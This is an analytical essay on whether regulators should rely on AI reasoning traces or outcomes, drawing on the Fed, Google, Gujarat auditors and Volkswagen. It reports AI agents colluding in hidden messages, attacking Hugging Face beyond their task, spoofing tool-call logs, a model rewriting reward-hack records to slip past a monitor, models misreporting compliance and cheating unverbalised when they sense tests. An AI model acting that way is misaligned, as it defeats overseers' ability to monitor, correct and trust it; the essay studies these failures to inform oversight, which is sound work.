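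Public criticism can also push developers to keep traces informative. In September 2026, reports that Astra used recurrent depth alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Brew's Whizy Kim reported that the company called preserving trace monitoring "a core goal" of its research, and Gizmodo reported that it promised additional monitoring for Astra. The criticism was awkward for Pachocki, the chief scientist, because he had co-written the 2025 paper that urged developers to measure and report monitorability, as The Next Web noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's critics complained that its traces might reveal too little, so a cleaner-looking trace would not have satisfied them.

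### A public score that developers adapted to

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranked AI models by popular vote. Visitors typed a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the one they preferred. The site turned these votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. A high rating was valuable publicity, so developers had a strong reason to want one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that the public ranking didn't list, they also collected contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers with such access could test many variants and publish only the best score.

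Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the model variants are equally good. Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. In an invented example with 27 equally good variants, where luck moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be, on average, about 20 points above the true level.

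Developers could also learn from the contests. In one of the paper's experiments, adding data from the site to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test built from similar prompts. The model may have partly improved at the kind of conversation visitors wanted, but the result also shows how useful access to the scoring process can be.

LMArena disputed the findings and said the paper contained factual errors. It argued that any developer could submit models for testing, that a company wasn't treated unfairly just because a rival chose to submit more, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use would make no sense. It also defended testing before release as a way for developers to learn which version people preferred. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models competed in the ranking. But in its reply, LMArena mainly defended private testing,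 and it acknowledged that Meta had tested models before the Llama 4 release.

Meta also gave LMArena an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that the public couldn't download. That version first ranked near the top. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was experimental, and it changed its own rules. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

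### From chatbot rankings to safety scorecards

The Arena case supports part of link B. At least one large developer put considerable effort into raising a public score, and the score became a worse guide to what the public would get. The case provides no evidence about hidden intent, because Meta's experimental model openly gave visitors the sort of answers they liked.

A safety scorecard would probably create a weaker incentive than the Arena rating at first, because the Arena rating advertised the product and few customers choose a chatbot by its safety grade. The incentive might become much stronger than the Arena's if a regulator used the scorecard to decide which models a company could release.

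The number of times a developer can try again also matters. Anthropic tested this by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that a training monitor would be less likely to catch it. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack would still have registered as a severe issue. When Anthropic allowed up to 50 edits and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe issue.

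Developers have few chances to experiment when an outside group compiles a scorecard once a year from published documents, but they can run an automated test privately as often as their budget allows. OpenAI's published monitorability tests are largely automated tests of this kind, so a developer could run them on every checkpoint and publish only the best result. That would still be safer than choosing the checkpoint whose reasoning looks cleanest, because it would favour the one whose traces seemed to reveal the most.

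## Other regulated fields: what happened when records were judged

Nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond when a regulator judges them by their models' reasoning traces, but other organisations have faced similar scrutiny for much longer. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee learned that the public would be able to read what they said in meetings. Google, which expected lawsuits, told its staff to choose their words carefully and did not keep many of their chats. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. The Gujarat evidence is the strongest because the researchers ran a randomised trial and measured the pollution themselves.

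### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes, and most didn't learn of the transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect it to do the same with future ones.

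Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". According to VoxEU, James Madison similarly thought that secrecy had been critical to the success of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested whether Greenspan was right. (Prat had earlier produced the model in which advisers conform when an employer watches their decisions.) The researchers took transcripts from the four years before the change and the four years after, and used software to count words, questions and numbers and to sort what members said by topic. In the policy debate, members asked 29% fewer questions after 1993 and made 16% fewer separate statements, but quoted 45% more numbers.

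These averages prove little by themselves. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed some short interjections, and the economy members were discussing had also changed. So Hansen and colleagues compared members with one another. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make than people who have worked at the Fed for decades, so publication should affect newcomers most. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all members equally at a given meeting, such as a recession.

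They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others react. The table shows how much more newcomers changed after 1993 than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| What changed | Prepared discussion of the economy | Debate on policy |
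|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity of topics to those of other members | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

Publication seems to have had two opposing effects, which Hansen and colleagues call discipline and conformity. Newcomers came to the first part of the meeting with more data and a wider range of topics than before, which suggests they had prepared more. In the second part, they spoke less often and kept closer to what everyone else was discussing.

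Quoting numbers is also an easy way to look well prepared, so the first effect could partly be for show. Hansen and colleagues partly address this by measuring influence. They checked whose topics other members later took up, using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over Greenspan, which is hard to explain if they were only quoting numbers for show. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

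The main comparison covers only 19 people, but it passed a useful check. When Hansen and colleagues pretended the change had happened in 1990, they found almost no differences between newcomers and veterans. The finding on dissent is the weakest. It relies on an estimate of how likely a member was to disagree, given the topics the member raised, and it loses statistical significance when the software sorts the text into 70 topics instead of 40.

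### Where the disagreement went

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already studied dissent more directly, using a record of who openly disagreed with Greenspan. They found evidence that publication had made members less willing to disagree aloud. In their 2004 working version, they report this for both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next. But they compared the whole committee before and after 1993, so other changes in those years could have contributed. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to the same kind of data, newcomers seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

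Members had always been readier to disagree in conversation than in a vote. According to the corrected figures in Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, voting members spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time between 1989 and 1997, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (The article originally gave the first figure as 28%.)

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used Meade's data to count disagreements in 32 meetings before 1993 and 32 after. Spoken dissents by voting members fell from 48 to 27, and dissenting votes fell even more, from 35 to 13. Publication alone does not easily explain the fall in dissenting votes, because the committee's votes had been public all along. Perhaps new members or Greenspan's growing authority had reduced disagreement of every kind.

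Swank and colleagues suggest instead that committee members had moved their arguments out of the formal meeting. In their model, members want to look competent, and a divided committee looks less competent than a united one. If the public can read the transcript of the formal meeting, members settle their differences privately beforehand and then present a common position, as Greenspan had predicted in 1993.

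The counts fit this theory fairly well. Spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5 among the Fed's governors, who work together in Washington and can easily meet in private. Among the presidents of the regional banks, who work in different cities, they fell only from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the governors' meeting the day before the formal meeting was a much truer exchange of ideas. But Meyer joined after the change, so his account can't show that private discussion had become more common. Several governors were also replaced during these years. Private meetings among governors also can't explain the conformity that Hansen and colleagues found, because their results became stronger when they left the governors out.

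For AI, the private meeting is the most worrying part of this case. A model that reasons in its activations and writes down only the presentable part would leave a similar record, with the conclusion but not the argument. The study's more encouraging result could also apply to AI, since pressure on the trace might lead a model to reason more carefully. The study supports something like link B, because it shows that people change what they say when they expect outsiders to read it. But nobody at the Fed was hiding misconduct, and the study provides no evidence on whether AI models hide bad intent.

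Hansen and colleagues draw a practical lesson from the Bank of England, whose rate-setters debate freely on one day and read prepared statements on the next. The bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, eight years later. An AI model's reasoning trace is more like the free debate than the prepared statements.

### Careful wording at Google

Google's case is closer to the worry about AI because the company was managing records that might be used against it. Two American courts described what it did.

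In *Epic v. Google*, the maker of Fortnite sued over the rules of Google's app store. Google had a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence once it could foresee the case. But its system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default, and Google left employees to decide which chats to keep. Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that many employees had kept none, and that some had deliberately moved sensitive discussions to chats that would disappear. He concluded that Google had intended to keep this evidence out of the litigation. At the trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

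Google told its search team in a 2011 presentation to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war or winning, according to Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 opinion in *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department's case about internet search. Google also taught employees, under the name Communicate with Care, to copy in a lawyer and ask for advice when they wrote about sensitive subjects, which could help keep the messages out of court. Mehta noted that the case had produced few openly anticompetitive messages of the kind seen in the government's earlier case against Microsoft, and attributed this partly to how well Google had trained its staff.

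This training is the nearest human equivalent to penalising alarming text in a reasoning trace. Google told people which words would look bad, and they used those words less. Google also destroyed part of the record, which shows that a company worried about legal discovery may find it easier to keep fewer records than to word them more carefully.

Despite the careful wording, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He relied heavily on the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, under which it paid more than $26 billion in 2021. These contracts and payments were much harder to disguise than the conversations about them. The conduct he ruled illegal had continued for years while staff learned to describe it more carefully.

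That doesn't show that the guidance hid bad intent. Many companies warn staff against loose talk for the legitimate reason that a court could misread it. An employee who writes about "crushing" a rival may only mean selling a better product. Nobody can now count how many of the deleted chats were incriminating. There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell how Google would have behaved if it had expected no lawsuits.

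Donato let the jury hold the missing chats against Google, while Mehta imposed no penalty because it would not have changed the ruling. Mehta warned, however, that the company might not avoid a penalty next time. If a missing record hurts a company less than a damaging one would, the company has an incentive to let the damaging record disappear.

Google is also a leading AI developer, but both cases concerned messages between people. They don't show how the company treats its models' traces.

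### Who paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends a report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a strict auditor could easily lose the next contract. The regulator thought so little of the reports that it barely read them.

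Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned about half to the reform and left the rest under the old rules. To find out what the plants really emitted, they sent engineers from independent technical colleges to repeat the auditor's readings at the same places, often within a couple of weeks. They called these visits backchecks.

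Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates (fine particles in smoke). An implausible 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The real readings in the backchecks were widely scattered, which rules out the innocent explanation for the bunching below the limit, that plants spent just enough on cleaning their smoke to pass. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the audits did. Some auditors had apparently measured nothing and written down a number that would pass without attracting attention, even for plants that were much cleaner, so the false reports hid good performance as well as bad. The prices support the idea that auditors skipped measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit,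 roughly $480 at the time, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

The reform made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers backchecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
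- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors reported much more honestly after the reform. Under the old rules, audits were 29 percentage points more likely than backchecks to show a reading within the legal limit. The reform cut that gap by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants covered by the reform, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

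Pollution also fell. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants covered by the reform than at plants in the other group. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants without further treatment averaged 191, and the legal limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

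The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues found a likely reason in the regulator's files. Plants slightly over a limit usually got a letter or a citation, while those at more than ten times the limit received a closure notice or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases. When reports were honest, the worst polluters had a strong reason to clean up, and the others had a much weaker one.

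The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. It shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They also introduced the reforms together, so the trial can't show which were necessary. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that pay mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time, auditors might have found ways to bribe the engineers who checked them.

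The trial is most relevant to AI for outside audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds worrying traces may have the same reason to stay quiet as one who found dirty smoke in Gujarat. Making auditors honest would solve only part of the problem. In Gujarat, the auditor wrote the misleading record, and a second measurement, the backcheck, exposed it. An AI model writes its own trace, so an auditor could report truthfully that the trace looked clean and still be wrong about the model. The equivalent of a backcheck would be a test with a known answer, like those in OpenAI's monitorability evaluations.

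### When scrutiny changed conduct

In these cases, scrutiny improved conduct where faking a good record was harder than earning one. A newcomer at the Fed who wanted to look well informed about the economy had to study it before discussing it in detail, but keeping quiet during the policy debate took no work. Google's employees could drop a word like "dominance" without changing any contracts. In Gujarat, a plant could originally buy a passing report for less than it cost to take the measurements. After the reform made such reports much harder to get, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

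The Gujarat trial also shows that scrutiny alone may not be enough. Plants in both groups already faced audits, and the same regulator had the power to close them. The groups differed in whether the regulator could believe the reports. Even with believable reports, conduct improved only where the penalties were severe. This fits the earlier model of a developer dividing its effort between safety and appearance, in which an institution can get better results by making appearance harder to fake or by penalizing actual harm more heavily.

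The pattern suggests that regulators of reasoning traces should worry most about rewards for leaving things out. A model can satisfy a rule against alarming sentences by omitting them, much as newcomers at the Fed asked fewer questions in the policy debate. A high monitorability score is harder to fake, because the trace has to contain something true. However, three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many ways besides how easy the record was to fake.

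An organisation can also change an AI model more deeply than it can change its employees. Google's guidance altered what employees wrote, but they still knew what they had done, and lawyers could question them under oath. Some ignored the guidance, and a few wrote messages about avoiding a record. Training can adjust a model over millions of attempts, in every copy at once, and may leave no version that would have written what the record omits. It could also remove the tendency to misbehave, which a memo about wording is unlikely to do in a company. The human cases may therefore understate both the danger and the possible benefit of putting pressure on reasoning traces.

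The other difference favours the overseer. Economists can't go back to 1993 and repeat the Fed's meetings without a transcript, so they had to compare newcomers with veterans and assume that nothing else had affected the two groups differently. In Gujarat, the typical backcheck came 10 days after the audit, when the plant might have been burning different fuel or running at a different load. An auditor with enough access to an AI model can run identical copies of it thousands of times, tell it in half of the runs that somebody is reading its trace, and compare how often it misbehaves in each half.

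Repeating a test helps only if the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance and could switch on their filters for the day. The backchecks worked partly because they came without warning. Carmakers have also programmed vehicles to run cleanly during emissions tests. Some AI models already write in their traces that they might be under evaluation, so an auditor would have to make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Developers can also repeat tests, and they usually have more computing power and better access than the auditor.

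## Reading traces or judging outcomes: what regulators should rely on

If an AI model can recognise a test, regulators have reason to distrust both its written reasoning and its actions during that test. Supporters of trace-based oversight would still start with the reasoning, while supporters of outcome-based evaluation would judge the model's actions, results and harms, whatever its reasoning looks like. Regulators need both kinds of evidence because each can expose failures in the other. Traces are most useful for stopping an action in progress and for working out why something went wrong, but penalties should rest mainly on what happened. Approving a model before release is the hardest case, because the worst harms haven't happened yet and a clean trace proves little.

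### What traces revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence for reading traces comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve data that proves it got in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

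Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

The traces suggest that most of the agents wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. From outside, the attack looked like an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* described it that way. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and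 the two motives overlap. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because protecting the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

The traces also exposed a flaw in the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks, and someone who saw only the scores would have wrongly concluded that the agents had broken into the programs as specified.

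The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

Knowing why an AI system did something matters for accountability as well as prevention. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise these systems. One incident it lists is a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. The tip alone doesn't show whether the agents thought the department was part of a simulation or knew it was real, and the two explanations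 would call for different remedies.

The law also tends to treat deliberate harm more severely than accidents. But a model's plan isn't the same as its developer's intention, so a trace alone isn't enough to convict a company, even if it helps show that the company knew of a danger.

### Traces that nobody read in time

In principle, reading the traces could have prevented the attack. The agents were writing openly about cheating roughly 54 hours before one of them got a Hugging Face server to return data that should have been off limits. The guardrails that OpenAI believes would have caught the attack didn't cover these experiments.

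OpenAI had noticed an outcome a few days earlier, when the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage on 4 July. The company's security staff began to investigate and dealt with the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access. They also wiped the store and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving each other messages again. The outage had alerted staff to a problem, but repairing the software couldn't remove the agents' reasons for misusing it.

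The traces were also hard to read afterwards. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Greenblatt wrote that this analysis was "often missing key details", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which also notes that OpenAI plans to rely on AI models to monitor traces in future.

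An AI reader can mislead, as it did in one case where an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it routine diagnostics. The AI model summarising the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had made the episode sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had slanted its analysis in their favour.

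OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation, supplied the datasets and could redact non-public information. It agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, and six of the questions closely matched ones that METR had already published. The investigators thought the company had been forthcoming and said that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A regulator investigating a less cooperative company would need legal power to obtain the same material.

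Models can also misbehave without writing anything about it, which is a more basic limitation. In July 2026, AISI published results from cybersecurity tests in which models search for hidden flags under stated rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models often didn't reason about cheating in their traces and didn't reliably admit it when asked, according to AISI's report as quoted by CyberScoop.

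In *The purchasable half*, scenarica reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases. At its cheating rate of 9.1%, that works out to about 37 of 43 cases. An overseer who read only traces would have had nothing to read in those runs. AISI looks for cheating by manually reviewing transcripts, which also record what the model did.

### What words can leave out

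One reason to judge outcomes is that a model can describe work it hasn't done. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a task. In one case, a user asks a model to open each of 50 files individually, without scripts or help from other agents. The model agrees, then summarises all 50 with a single command. Its reply looks compliant, but the log of its tool calls (the commands through which it acts on other software) shows the shortcut.

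Under default conditions, none of six models followed such instructions in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it. Nine people who read only the models' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. AI auditors identified 40% of them on average.

The models could follow procedures. When Shin removed the tools that made shortcuts possible, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. Models also complied 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail, so an auditor who checked only whether the trail existed might have been falsely reassured about the rest of the work.

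Shin argues from information theory that no reader, human or machine, could ever detect the problem from text alone. The argument uses the data processing inequality:

*I*(behaviour; verdict) ≤ *I*(behaviour; text)

Here *I* is mutual information, as in Bakker and Anwar's training method. A reader who has only the text can't learn more about the behaviour than the text contains. This limit makes detection impossible only if the text contains no information about the behaviour, for instance because models write the same things whether or not they comply. Shin's human raters saw the models' outputs but not their reasoning traces. A trace might contain a plan to process all the files at once, which could let a reader catch the shortcut. The experiments therefore support checking logs, but they don't show that traces are useless. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason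 at length before answering.

An incident at AISI on 28 July 2026 shows that an overseer can intervene on the evidence of actions alone. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. However, the agents had already acted by the time the security team noticed the transfers.

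### When agents fake the record of their actions

Shin compares the tool-call log to a mirror because the surrounding software produces it, not the model. The Hugging Face attack showed that an agent can sometimes tamper with the log. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked together on ways to fake them. They eventually found a way to make the log show one command while the computer ran another. In a test, the log showed a command that should have printed "REAL" but gave its output as "SPOOFTEST".

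METR found clear signs of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small experiment, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the log. More thorough tampering might have escaped notice. An overseer can make tampering harder by recording actions on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

The agents showed no similar tendency to alter their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One wrote openly about creating a "sanitized fake trajectory". METR isn't sure why the agents were so careless about what their reasoning revealed, but suggests that, because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, the models may have learned to write them without regard to who reads them.

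If that explanation is right, the agents tried to falsify only the record they expected to affect their score, which supports the central worry about rewarding clean-looking traces. But METR offers other explanations, such as the agents' reading of the ExploitGym paper, and nobody has tested them against one another.

### Harm that comes too late to count

Judging outcomes works best when bad outcomes are frequent enough to measure and small enough to tolerate, and catastrophic harm from AI is neither. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explained that the threat of paying for harm afterwards may not deter a company enough, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns or the company might escape a lawsuit. Either possibility gives regulators a reason to set safety rules in advance.

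Testing in advance takes many runs to show that serious harm is rare. If a model causes no serious harm in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without serious harm.

Traces could warn testers much sooner if models write down harmful plans more often than they carry them out. Suppose a model causes serious harm in one run in 100,000 but writes a plan for it in one run in 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one plan, but about 300,000 for the same chance of seeing the harm. This advantage is probably the strongest reason to use traces before release. It disappears if the developer has trained the model to leave its plans out of the trace.

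### Models that recognise a test

Even a very large number of tests won't help if the model behaves differently outside them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

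The effect of a model's remarks about being tested seems to vary between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers little or not at all. A regulator therefore can't assume that mentioning a test makes a model behave better.

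Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether training has made a model safer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on training models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. If a model recognises every test, outcome tests alone can't distinguish a general reduction in covert behaviour from better behaviour during tests.

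In this situation, traces can keep a regulator from relying on misleading outcome evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. If a developer had trained those remarks away, perhaps to make the model's traces look less suspicious, the evaluator might have trusted the model's good behaviour and approved it.

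### Passing the test and failing on the road

Carmakers have shown how badly an outcome measure can fail when a product recognises the test. In a 2014 study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

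Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise the official test, and fully ran the pollution controls only during that test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first notice of violation, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars. Volkswagen said about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

Carmakers could also make their results look better without hidden software, because the official European test let them choose favourable conditions, such as which equipment to fit. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge et al., 2016) reports that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. A regulator who relied on the official figures would have greatly overestimated how much cleaner cars had become.

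The Volkswagen case isn't a reason for regulators to give up on outcomes, because researchers exposed the fraud by measuring the same pollutant under more realistic conditions. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. That is harder than measuring exhaust because there is no comparable instrument for detecting deception.

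A performance-based rule requires a company to achieve a result and lets it choose how. Such rules are popular because they leave room for cheaper and better methods, but Coglianese (2017) finds in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that support for them rests more on theory than on evidence. The rules depend on regulators being able to define and measure the result they want. If the test covers only part of that result, a company can satisfy the rule without achieving its purpose.

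Volkswagen wasn't the first to do this. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) discusses American truck engines of the 1990s that passed the official test but polluted more on the highway. Seven manufacturers settled with the US government in 1998 over about 1.3 million engines, but the settlement didn't deter Volkswagen.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe an alternative for cases where regulators can't easily measure results and companies differ too much to follow the same method. Regulators can require each company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and document the work. The European Code of Practice and the American state laws on safety frameworks apply much of this approach to AI. But a company can produce good paperwork without controlling its risks well, so regulators still need some independent evidence of what its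 models do.

### Surgeons and their report cards

Death is among the hardest outcomes to fake. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon could improve a score by operating better or, if the adjustment didn't fully account for patients' illness, by avoiding those who were likely to die.

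Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients there were healthier before surgery. Their hospital spending in the previous year, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to patients in other states. Treatment became more expensive overall, and sicker heart-attack patients had worse results. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

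Other evidence is more favourable. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery among elderly patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Both findings can be true, because Peterson and colleagues counted deaths among people who had the operation, while Dranove and colleagues also followed heart-attack patients who didn't have it. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, deaths after surgery can fall even as heart-attack patients overall do worse.

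The scores also depended on written records. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that New York hospitals recorded chronic lung disease in 6.9% of bypass patients in 1989 and 17.4% in 1991. Some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, but recording more illness also lowered a surgeon's adjusted death rate, even if just as many patients died.

An AI developer might adapt to a published incident rate in similar ways. It could stop its models from attempting dangerous tasks, which might be what the regulator wanted. It could also blame incidents on users, or lower its rate by counting millions of trivial tasks. If a model caused 10 incidents in a million tasks, adding nine million easy tasks with no incidents would cut the reported rate by 90% without preventing any harm. A regulator would have to check how the developer counted both tasks and incidents.

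### Judging people by process or by results

Psychologists have tested whether people think better when they must justify how they reached a decision or when only the result counts. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. The audience also needs a legitimate reason to ask, and people must not know what it wants to hear.

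The last condition matters most for reasoning traces. When people know what an audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. A regulator that penalised alarming sentences would be telling developers what it wanted to read, so much of the evidence for process accountability wouldn't apply to it.

Later experiments weakened the case for a general preference for judging process. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, asked people to make judgments from several clues. When each clue contributed separately to the answer, people who had to justify their process did better than those judged on results. This advantage disappeared when the right answer depended on how the clues combined. Having to explain their method helped people with analysis they could put into words but did little for judgments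 that relied on remembering similar cases.

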